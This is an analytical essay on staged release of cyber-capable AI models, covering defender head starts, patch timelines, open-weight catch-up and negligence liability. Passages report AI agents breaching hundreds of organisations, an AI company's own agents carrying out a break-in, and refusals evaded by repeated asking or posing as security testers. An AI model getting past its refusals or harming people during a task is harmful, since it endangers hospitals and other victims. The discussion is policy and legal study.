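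Embargo also predictably loses, because a pre-release lasting all 48 weeks keeps the model from the attacker for just as long, with the same losses from delay, and gives the defender a better model. The game is therefore really a comparison of early access with immediate public release.

The installation rate is probably too optimistic. The nine weeks come from an average repair time of 63 days in the software sector, but in the game everyone has installed the patch by then. If users install a patch at an even pace and take 63 days on average, the last of them finish after 126 days.

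The game also has a single defender, who gets the new model at once and can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the defender's strength. A hospital outside the early-access programme, for example, is still using older tools. The developer in the game counts all the damage to the defender as its own loss. A real company may not, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that it could choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

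The weakest assumption is that the attacker can't get an equally good model from anyone else during the head start. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. A 168-day head start beginning with Project Glasswing in April 2026 would have lasted until September or October. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed one of AISI's attack simulations too, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so criminals couldn't use all its abilities freely, but Anthropic still couldn't count on 168 days without a rival.

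The study argues plausibly that defenders should go first because they have more to do than attackers. It says its figures identify a good strategy, not a precise duration.

### How quickly attackers use a patch

After a maker publishes a patch, owners need to install it before someone uses it to build an exploit. In a test in May 2026, researchers used Claude Code to watch for an announced security fix to Drupal, a system for running websites. They had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch appeared, according to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. A person had to step in when the model got stuck, but the researcher who describes the test thinks an expert without AI would have needed at least two days.

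Real attackers have been nearly as fast. PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, warned its customers of two flaws in August. Four days later, an attacker began building exploits for them, then used AI agents for most of the break-ins. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that the attacker started with an empty workspace and breached the first victim in under four hours. At one point the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. More than half the victims were in education.

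The PaperCut agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so withholding the newest American model wouldn't have stopped them. But ordinary precautions still help when the patch is late. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the agents gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, and that a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, blocked at least one attempt.

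Averages show the same trend. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, which means that attacks began an average of a week before the patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can pull such an average below zero, so a negative average doesn't show that attackers usually strike before a patch is released.

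The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, measures the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first confirmed attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* reports that the dashboard's estimated average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. The dashboard's forecast of one minute for 2027 is an extrapolation and deserves less weight.

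All these figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Google observed attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The true share is higher, since Google can't see every attack and some will come later. Still, a developer needn't wait for every patch if it can tell which flaws attackers are likely to want. Flaws that let a stranger run commands remotely are likely candidates. An AI research agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure.

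Knowing roughly what a secret flaw is about may now be enough to find it with AI agents. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents did this well before the public patch. This makes a long head start riskier than it looks, since hundreds of early users will know roughly what everyone is fixing. It also weakens the case for early notices that name a product, like those Project Zero began issuing in 2025.

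### How slowly owners install one

Published figures for how long patches take to install differ widely because they measure different things. Qualys found a median of nine days between detecting a flaw and closing it, while Verizon's median for a full fix was 43 days. The nine days probably describe single machines, whereas a full fix covers every affected machine in an organisation. In data that the rating agency Moody's published in October 2026, the median was 87 days for flaws that attackers already use and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's counts from the day a flaw becomes public, which may be long before an organisation notices it. All three sets of data predate Mythos Preview.

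A release board can start from a rough sum. Makers took a median of 42 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2026. Adding Verizon's 43 days gives about 12 weeks, and adding Moody's 87 days instead gives about 18. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and half of all cases take longer, but a head start of two or three weeks is clearly too short for most repairs to reach users. It might be enough for a browser that updates itself.

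A longer head start would still leave some systems unrepaired. In Qualys's data, 9% of the cases of flaws known to be under attack, about 47 million, remain open with no repair in sight. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys followed four business products for more than two years, during which the share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Many of these servers are probably abandoned.

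Owners of the file-transfer product Cleo upgraded at a median rate of 1.9% a month until a ransomware gang claimed to be attacking it. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that Censys could still see had moved to a newer version. A developer may therefore protect more people by convincing owners that an attack is likely than by delaying release another month without warning them.

Some owners are hard to warn. Censys counted about 134,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Roughly 70% of them were on consumer or mobile networks, where public records list the network provider instead of the system's owner. The providers could pass on a warning, and a head start is long enough to arrange that.

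Owners can also protect a machine before they patch it by switching off the faulty feature, blocking access to it from outside or filtering the traffic that reaches it. These measures can take hours instead of weeks, although somebody has to test that they work. A developer should therefore count machines that owners have protected in other ways as well as those they have patched.

Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in only 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password. A board that assumes patches will prevent all the attacks a new model might enable will overestimate what delaying its release achieves.

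### How soon others catch up

The value of waiting also depends on how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding or exploiting a single flaw. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The longer figure comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On the 32-step company network, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI tested few networks and trusts this result less.

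Open-weight models are also cheap to attack with. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, and it occasionally refused a task, but the testers could get past a refusal by asking again a few times.

If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June that open-weight models could soon match it. But AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The gap could widen for a while if that jump is hard to copy.

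Four months is about 17 weeks, and the rough estimate for repairs was 12 to 18 weeks. A developer at the frontier therefore has just about enough time for the most important repairs if it starts at once. If it spends two months negotiating contracts with early users, it will probably run out of time. A developer three months behind the frontier has only about a month before open-weight models catch up with its own.

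The gap is an average of past releases, and no company has promised to keep to it, so a developer should watch which rival models attackers can use rather than simply scheduling its public release for month four.

### Open-weight release

A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake about timing by withdrawing the model, but an open-weight developer can't.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a one in ten chance of enabling attacks that cause $100 million of damage a week, and otherwise does no harm. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three weeks, the attacks cause at most $300 million of damage, so the expected harm is $30 million. If the developer releases the weights and the attacks continue for a year, the damage is $5.2 billion and the expected harm is $520 million. Hand's formula therefore justifies a far longer or more expensive wait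 before releasing the weights, even though the model is the same.

Waiting longer delays the benefits of open-weight models. According to AISI, a hospital could run one without sending patient data to an outside company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model it relies on. Small defenders who can't get into an early-access programme may benefit most.

An open-weight developer might argue that defenders have already had their head start. If its model is five months behind the best closed models, security teams have had five months to find the same flaws using the closed ones. This is a fair point if they used the time. But by November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so the developer should check what has been fixed before relying on other companies' programmes.

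A developer has a stronger justification for releasing a model if someone else has already published an equally capable open-weight one, but the first developer to publish at a given level can't make that argument. That developer's release also cuts short every other company's head start. In the worked example, a single upload on day 30 would make it pointless for anyone else to keep waiting.

The first developer can reduce the risk by hosting the model for several months before it publishes the weights. Defenders can use it in that time, and the developer can see what people try to do with it. Little misuse in those months would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an attacker who knows that the weights will be published has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody can monitor.

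### Ending the wait

A promise to wait "until defenders are ready" commits a developer to very little, because the developer can decide for itself when that is. It should state in advance what will end the wait. All the obvious conditions are useful, but people can abuse any of them.

| What ends the wait | Advantage | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | The developer reports flaws late and lets the time run out |
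| A share of flaws patched | It follows actual repairs | The developer leaves difficult flaws out of the count, or a software maker stalls |
| A share of machines protected | It comes closest to measuring safety | The developer counts only products that update themselves |
| A rival's equal model | It prevents pointless waiting | The developer exaggerates what the rival's model can do |

A head start of fixed length is easy to check, and software makers can't delay a model's release by ignoring reports. But the period can end without any flaws being repaired. A developer could announce a 90-day head start, spend 80 days on contracts and send its reports in the last ten. The period should therefore start when defenders have working access and software makers have the first serious reports, rather than when the developer announces it.

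The percentage of flaws patched depends on which flaws the developer counts. Suppose it finds 1,000 serious flaws, reports 400 and learns that makers have patched 320. It could truthfully announce that 80% of the flaws it reported have patches, although only 32% of the flaws it found do. It could also improve the percentage by no longer looking for flaws. To prevent this, it could name the most important products at the start, have an outside reviewer choose which flaws count, and publish how many flaws have been found, reported, patched and protected against.

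Developers should not require 100%. Because 9% of cases stay open indefinitely, even a 95% target might never be met. Companies that already have access might also not want to meet the target quickly. A security firm that sells scans with a restricted model loses an advantage when everyone else gets the model, so it shouldn't have the final say on whether defenders need more time.

A combination of conditions is harder to abuse than any single one. For a hosted frontier model, the developer might commit to a head start of at least 60 days, then review every 30 days whether makers have patched the most dangerous flaws and whether the named products are mostly protected. The 60-day minimum is a judgement, not a result of the game. It leaves time for products that update quickly, and the reviews allow for slower ones. After 180 days, roughly the upper end of the lag that AISI measured, the developer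 would have to release the model or explain publicly what another month's delay would achieve.

The developer should immediately review the head start if a rival releases an equally capable model to the public, or if someone steals the developer's model weights. Even after a theft, a public release would add to the danger, because one gang with a stolen copy can do less damage than thousands of criminals with accounts.

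## Whether a court would find negligence or recklessness

A developer that cuts short defenders' head start, or never offers one, may have to defend that decision in court. Suppose a company sells access to a new model that its own tests showed can build working exploits. A rival had given defenders 90 days' early access to a similar model, but the company gave them none. Six weeks after the release, criminals with paid accounts pose as security testers to get past the model's refusals. They use the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and shut down the hospital's systems. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to a hospital further away, and she loses the use of her right arm because of the delay. The hospital loses $20 million through cancelled operations and extra staff. The attack also ruins the control units of two scanners, which cost $1 million to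 replace.

Nobody can trace the criminals, so the patient and the hospital both sue the developer for negligence. Under American law, each must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking too little care, and that the breach caused harm of a kind for which courts award damages.

No court was known to have ruled on a case like this by late November 2026. OpenAI faces lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in, including one by California's attorney general (The Munich Eye, *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures linked to cyberattack*), but OpenAI's own agents carried out that attack, not its customers. The closest suits about customers involve chatbots and violence. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let one of them continue in April, but he decided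 only that it could run alongside a similar case in a state court. OpenAI was still asking a federal court on 25 November to dismiss claims over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

The law on the invented case is therefore unsettled, and any answer has to be reasoned from older cases about guns, tugboats and anthrax. The answer may also differ between states, because each has its own negligence law.

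### Whether the developer owed a duty

The general rule favours the patient. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 7, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. Robert Rabin's *Enabling Torts* (1999) discusses such cases, including handing a car to someone plainly unfit to drive.

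The developer would rely on a comment to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, about conduct that is otherwise "ordinary and normal", such as selling cars or firearms. Some buyers will foreseeably misuse these products, but under the comment a judge should consider the public consequences before letting a jury decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers needn't find out whether a buyer has a driving licence.

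Selling accounts for a general-purpose model is fairly ordinary by now, but selling the public one that can write zero-day exploits is not. The developers that vet security staff before giving them such abilities evidently don't treat it as ordinary. The comment will help developers more as models that can write these exploits become common.

The hardest precedent for the patient to overcome is probably *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for marketing the guns carelessly, and New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturers owed them no duty. The court wanted stronger evidence that the manufacturers were a direct link in the chain leading to the shootings and could realistically have prevented them. A gun usually passes through a wholesaler and a shop, and often through several later owners or a thief, before a criminal fires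 it. The court also worried about the very large number of possible claimants.

The developer of a hosted model sells access directly to the criminal, can see his requests and can close his account, so it has much more power to prevent the crime than a gun manufacturer does. But the number of possible claimants is at least as large, since almost everyone depends on software that someone could attack. The developer of an open-weight model looks more like a gun manufacturer because it can't control the copies. A judge might still hesitate to excuse it for that reason, because it chose to give up control and could have helped defenders before releasing the model.

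Other courts have found a duty of care even when a criminal caused the harm. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a man died after someone sent anthrax through the post, and his widow blamed poor security at a government laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory working with such material must take reasonable care to stop people from stealing and misusing it. Ramakrishnan cites the case to show that courts often recognise a duty when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. The case would help a plaintiff more against a developer that let someone steal its weights than against one that sold access openly, because a model has many good uses, whereas a laboratory is not supposed to distribute anthrax to the public.

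Ramakrishnan thinks some people in the industry believe developers should never be liable for misuse. He calls that position indefensible but leaves open how far liability should extend. He imagines one model that teaches a beginner to code so well that the pupil later robs a crypto wallet, and another that sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread more malware. He thinks hardly any court would hold the developer liable merely for releasing either model. He also thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, since the threat of long lawsuits could discourage developers from offering useful capabilities.

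In the Florida litigation, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The patient in the invented case can reply that she blames the developer for not helping software makers and hospitals prepare before it had any customers for the model, not for missing one customer's plan.

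OpenAI also says it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech also covers the company. These defences are better suited to a chatbot that answers questions than to a model that writes and runs an exploit.

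A court would probably recognise a duty to the patient if the developer hosted the model and its own tests had shown this danger. She would have a better chance in California than in New York, because California judges start from a general duty and look for reasons to limit it.

### Whether one rival's programme sets the standard

If the developer owed a duty, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have given defenders time to prepare before releasing the model. Jurors can use the Hand formula to weigh the burden of waiting against the harm that waiting would prevent, but they will also want to know what other developers do.

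In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one company in the trade routinely fitted its tugs with radios. Judge Hand nevertheless held the owners of the two tugs responsible, because a reliable radio was cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

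The patient could therefore win even if most developers gave nobody early access. A rival's 90-day programme shows that a head start is possible, and a jury may treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The jury doesn't have to adopt it as the standard, because a developer can sometimes do more than the law requires. The programmes that three leading developers had run by November 2026 are better evidence than one company's practice, but they differ so much that a lawyer would struggle to derive a standard number of days from them.

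A head start also costs far more than a radio, and there is less evidence that it works. The developer's lawyers would point out that few of the flaws Anthropic reported had patches months later, and that the criminals lied to get past the model's safeguards. The patient would have a stronger case by also citing several cheaper precautions the developer didn't take, such as sending reports to the makers of widely used remote-access software and warning hospitals.

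The model's benefits, such as better medical diagnosis, count in the developer's favour, which is partly why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law. They are a strong argument against a claim that the developer should never have released the model, but a weaker one against a claim that it should first have given defenders time to prepare, because the public could have used a version with the cyber abilities blocked in the meantime. Ramakrishnan lists staged and structured release among the ways to reduce misuse, though he doesn't argue that every developer that skips them is negligent.

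He also proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a teenager to kill himself, the jury could infer from its behaviour alone that the developer was careless. This would do little for the patient, because a model tricked by a skilful lie hasn't malfunctioned as plainly. She would still need the developer's test reports, emails and release plans to prove carelessness.

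### Proving that a head start would have helped

The patient has to show that the criminals used this model. If the developer hosts it, the logs may prove this. If the criminals downloaded the weights, there may be no record. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to release the weights, which is the riskier option. But in a negligence case, a court is more likely to find that a developer breached its duty of care if it released the weights without good reason.

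The patient must also show that the model made a difference. The developer will say that the criminals could have used a rival's model or done the work themselves. Experts could test this by giving older and freely available models the software that was attacked and seeing whether they find the flaw and build the exploit. If several succeed, her claim may well fail. If none does, she has evidence that the developer's model made a difference. Few lawyers have had such evidence in cases about guns, because the criminal could usually have bought a different gun.

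Even then, she has to show that her injury resulted from defenders' lack of a head start, not just from the release. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 days' early access would have given defenders an 80% chance of finding this flaw. If they had found it, the maker would have had an 80% chance of patching it in time, and the hospital would then have had a 70% chance of installing the patch. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%. A civil claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not, so she would lose on these figures.

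If the developer had already found the flaw and failed to report it, the calculation no longer includes the chance that defenders would have discovered it, and the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Failing to report a known flaw therefore puts a developer at much greater risk in court than not having an early-access programme.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, thinks people injured by AI models will often lose because they can't provide this kind of proof. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the rules when the rules would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after a hospital told her to take too much of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a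 jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain learned that a sailor had last been seen more than five hours earlier and didn't turn back to look for him. The court made the shipowner pay in full, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the man.

These cases help the patient, but perhaps less than Ramakrishnan hopes. The plaintiff's lung disease in *Zuchowicz* was rare enough to make the overdose an obvious possible cause, whereas criminals were shutting down hospitals long before these models existed. If the patient had strong evidence of carelessness and some evidence that defenders were good at finding such flaws, a judge might let a jury decide whether defenders with a head start would have fixed the flaw. With only a general complaint that defenders needed more time, the patient would probably lose before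 trial.

Courts distrust arguments from timing, such as the claim that if the developer had waited 90 days, the criminals would not have had the model that night and the ambulance would have reached the nearest hospital. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a tram driver had been speeding when the wind blew a tree down onto his tram. He would have been somewhere else if he had kept to the limit, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court treated that as chance and let him recover despite his speeding. Releasing a model early does make attacks more likely, whereas speeding doesn't make trees more likely to fall. The patient still has to show, however, that defenders would have used the extra time to prevent this attack or others like it.

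The attacker's crime is a smaller obstacle to liability. An unforeseeable crime can break the chain of causation between carelessness and harm. But the usual exception, set out in the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* that Ramakrishnan cites, is that people remain liable if their conduct was careless because it invited that kind of crime. A caretaker who leaves the front door unlocked can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. The Indian Express reports that California has also barred developers from blaming the AI, though they can still deny that their own conduct caused the injury.

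### Sharing the blame with the hospital

The patient would have an easier case against the hospital than against the AI developer. After a ransomware attack disrupted care at Kettering Health, an American hospital network, for more than two weeks in 2025, patients filed over 200 lawsuits against the network. Journal-News' *Kettering Health faces hundreds of lawsuits stemming from 2025 cyberattack* describes claims over delayed cancer screening and missed prescriptions. In the lead case, a woman says she couldn't refill her pain medication after surgery and could walk for only five minutes at a time. The patients argue that the network should have foreseen an attack and planned for it, which doesn't require them to prove anything about an AI model.

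If the patient in the invented case sues both the hospital and the developer, the jury may divide the blame. Suppose it values her injury at $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the criminals, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the developer. In some states the developer would owe only its own share, $300,000, and she would never collect the criminals' $1.2 million. Other states can make a defendant that failed to guard against a crime pay the criminals' share as well, so the developer could owe $1.5 million. The hospital's failings therefore reduce what the developer owes more often than they defeat the claim.

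### Why the hospital may recover less than the patient

The patient suffered a physical injury, the kind of harm negligence law protects against most fully. She needn't argue that the law covers her injury, but she does need doctors to testify that prompt treatment would probably have saved her arm.

Most of the hospital's loss is money, and American courts usually refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by strangers. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a repair yard damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court denied that company's claim because the propeller belonged to someone else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender who relied on them lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim, fearing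 that accountants would otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people. Ramakrishnan confirms that the rule is still in force.

The hospital can claim for its two scanners, because the attack physically damaged them, and perhaps for income it lost while they were out of use. The other $20 million is much harder to recover. The hospital could argue that the criminals damaged its property by scrambling its records, but courts disagree on whether lost data counts as physical damage. It would have a better chance in New Jersey, where the state Supreme Court let an airline claim its financial losses in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985). A chemical leak from a rail car had forced the airline to evacuate its terminal, and the court allowed the claim because the railway had particular reason to foresee the losses.

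The hospital in the invented case has never dealt with the developer, and a contract between them would change its position. Indiana University Health claims to have lost more than $66 million when a 2024 attack stopped a billing company, Change Healthcare, from processing its payments. Becker's Hospital Review's *IU Health, Tampa General sue Change Healthcare over 2024 cyberattack fallout* reports that the hospital system's lawsuit relies on agreements that required the company to take security measures.

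Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This would let people recover some financial losses. He opposes a general duty to prevent financial crime by others, because a programming teacher could then be liable for a pupil's fraud. The invented attack is somewhere in between. If the model only explained the flaw, the case resembles the teacher's. If the model broke into the hospital and moved through the network largely by itself, his proposal might cover the hospital's $20 million, but no court has to adopt it.

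### What the developer's own warnings prove

Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a developer is reckless only if the risk was known or obvious and the precaution it skipped was so light a burden that skipping it showed indifference. A public warning like OpenAI's of 7 August 2026 helps to prove that the developer knew of the risk, but not that it was indifferent. The warning may be part of a record of careful testing, and a company that spent weeks on safeguards after issuing it would show it to the jury in its own defence.

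Even if a jury in the hypothetical case didn't find it reckless to deny defenders a head start, it might still find it reckless not to report a flaw that the developer had already found.

A finding of recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a developer found reckless could owe up to about $20 million in total for a $2 million injury. Many states set lower limits or require stronger proof. Lawyers for a victim's family in the Florida shooting litigation are accusing OpenAI of "conscious disregard", according to FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT*.

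Warnings can also help the patient prove causation. Ramakrishnan notes that courts are sometimes more lenient about proof of cause when the defendant's conduct was especially bad. A court that saw a damning internal memo could therefore let a jury consider whether a head start would have closed the flaw, even though the memo doesn't mention that flaw.

A developer is unlikely to get much sympathy from a court by arguing that it couldn't have made the model any safer. Ramakrishnan argues that if the developer knew the remaining danger was serious, this defence exposes it to punitive damages, because it could have chosen not to release the model.

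### The case for stricter liability

Some lawyers would not require the patient to prove a lack of reasonable care. American courts impose strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault, for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI now fits this description because its guardrails will always be imperfect. He would make a model's host and its user each liable for all of the harm. Courts would no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was, and developers would have a financial reason to build better safeguards.

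Strict liability would remove the patient's hardest problem, which is proving that giving defenders a head start would have prevented her injury. She would still have to show that the model caused it. Strict liability would help the hospital less. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical harm, not to financial loss or stolen data, though he thinks they could extend it.

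Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to misuse. They have generally imposed it on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them, and under the *Restatement (Third)* an activity in common use can't qualify. He also sees no clear line between abnormally dangerous abilities and ordinary ones. A model that attacks a power grid unaided may seem easy to classify, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is harder, and one that finds flaws in simple code is a programming tool. To separate them, a judge would have to compare risks and benefits, which negligence law already involves. Porcaro's main example, the Hugging Face break-in, avoids part of this difficulty because OpenAI was running the agents itself, so his argument is stronger there than in a case about paying customers.

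Weil has suggested that governments could subsidise useful AI while developers pay for all the harm it does. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from blocking particular kinds of answers. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code, it will refuse to write that code even for the many people who need it for honest work. This is a danger for defenders, who already complain about refusals.

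Ramakrishnan seems to be right that the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all can be negligent, though Weil argues that negligence law covers only missing precautions. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid remarked that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. The woman hit by the ball still lost her case, because the chance of such an accident was tiny.

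Ramakrishnan's argument from bankruptcy is more doubtful. It concerns disasters that cause more damage than everything the developer owns could cover, such as an attack that spreads through thousands of hospitals. Under strict liability, the developer loses the same amount however careful it was, so it has too little reason to spend more on safety. Under negligence, extra care may save it from paying at all. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and has a choice of three safety programmes. The table shows the total consequences.

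| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for everyone. If courts excused any developer with the advanced programme, it would choose that one instead, because its cost would fall from $75 million to $50 million. But under the Hand formula, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. If courts required that programme, the developer would go back to the basic one, which would cost it $60 million instead of $200 million. Negligence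 law gives a better result than strict liability here only if courts require less than they should, or if juries are likely to excuse a developer that falls short. Neither rule works well when the defendant can't pay, which supports Ramakrishnan's own view that lawsuits can't replace regulation before release.

### Whether the model was a defective product

Products liability makes commercial sellers liable for defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. A federal trial judge in Florida decided in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot was one, while OpenAI is arguing in another court there that ChatGPT isn't, according to Field.

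A more basic problem for the patient is that the lack of a head start isn't a defect in the model's design, since the model is the same whether or not defenders had it first. She could claim that its refusals were too easy to get around and that a safer design was available. But her complaint about preparation concerns how the company released the model, and Ramakrishnan argues that a jury can consider this more directly under negligence. Products liability would also not cover thefts of weights from a developer's servers, and it probably wouldn't cover open-weight releases without a commercial motive.

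Some courts ask whether a product was as safe as its consumers expected, a test that can fit poorly when the victim is someone else. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, injured people sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser they believed the bomber had used. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a model that works as its customers expect might not be defective, even if some of those customers are criminals.

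### How an English court might see it

English judges are also generally reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case that English courts follow, vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords decided that the owner, who hadn't known of earlier trouble there, was not liable. Lord Goff accepted some exceptions, including for people who carelessly create a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. He gave the example of a villager who keeps fireworks in an unlocked shed, allowing mischievous boys to get in and start a fire.

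The developer is more like the villager than like Littlewoods, the cinema owner. It created the dangerous ability and sold access to it, whereas Littlewoods only owned an empty building. But the criminals in the invented case had to lie to get what they wanted, unlike children playing with matches. An English judge might think that the model's refusals were a reasonable precaution, comparable to a lock on the villager's shed.

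In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer in a busy street knocked over an elderly passer-by. The UK Supreme Court held them liable and stressed that people generally have a duty not to injure others through careless actions, even if they have no duty to rescue them. The patient's case is therefore probably stronger if she says the developer released a dangerous model than if she says it failed to help hospitals. Her lawyers should argue that each missing precaution made the release careless.

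The hospital would do no better in England than in most American states. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), builders cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from further work during the power cut. On that approach, the developer might have to pay for the scanners, but not for most of the cancelled operations. English courts also award punitive damages in very few situations, so proving recklessness would usually add less to the patient's damages than it would in the United States.

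### Which elements are hardest

Causation would probably defeat the most claims, because a claimant has to show what defenders would have done if they had been given time to prepare. Whether the developer owed a duty is nearly as uncertain, and a judge in a state that follows *Hamilton* closely could end the case on that ground. Breach is easier to prove against a developer that recorded the danger and did nothing to help defenders. The hospital's claim for financial loss is likely to fail in most states whatever the developer did.

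The patient's case could quickly become stronger if the logs showed that the model found the flaw, and the developer's staff had found it a month earlier and told nobody. Many defendants would settle rather than let a jury see that evidence, but such settlements leave the law unclear. Ramakrishnan notes that the parties in *Garcia*, the first major lawsuit over a chatbot built on a modern AI model, settled in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling that the chatbot was a product.

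## What statutes require and what regulators and claimants are doing

Legislatures can settle in advance some questions that a court would otherwise have to decide after an attack. A statute could require a developer to assess how its model adds to attackers' abilities, publish a safety plan, hold the model back while the risk is too high, or help defenders prepare. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI that mostly require assessments and plans, and none clearly requires developers to help defenders.

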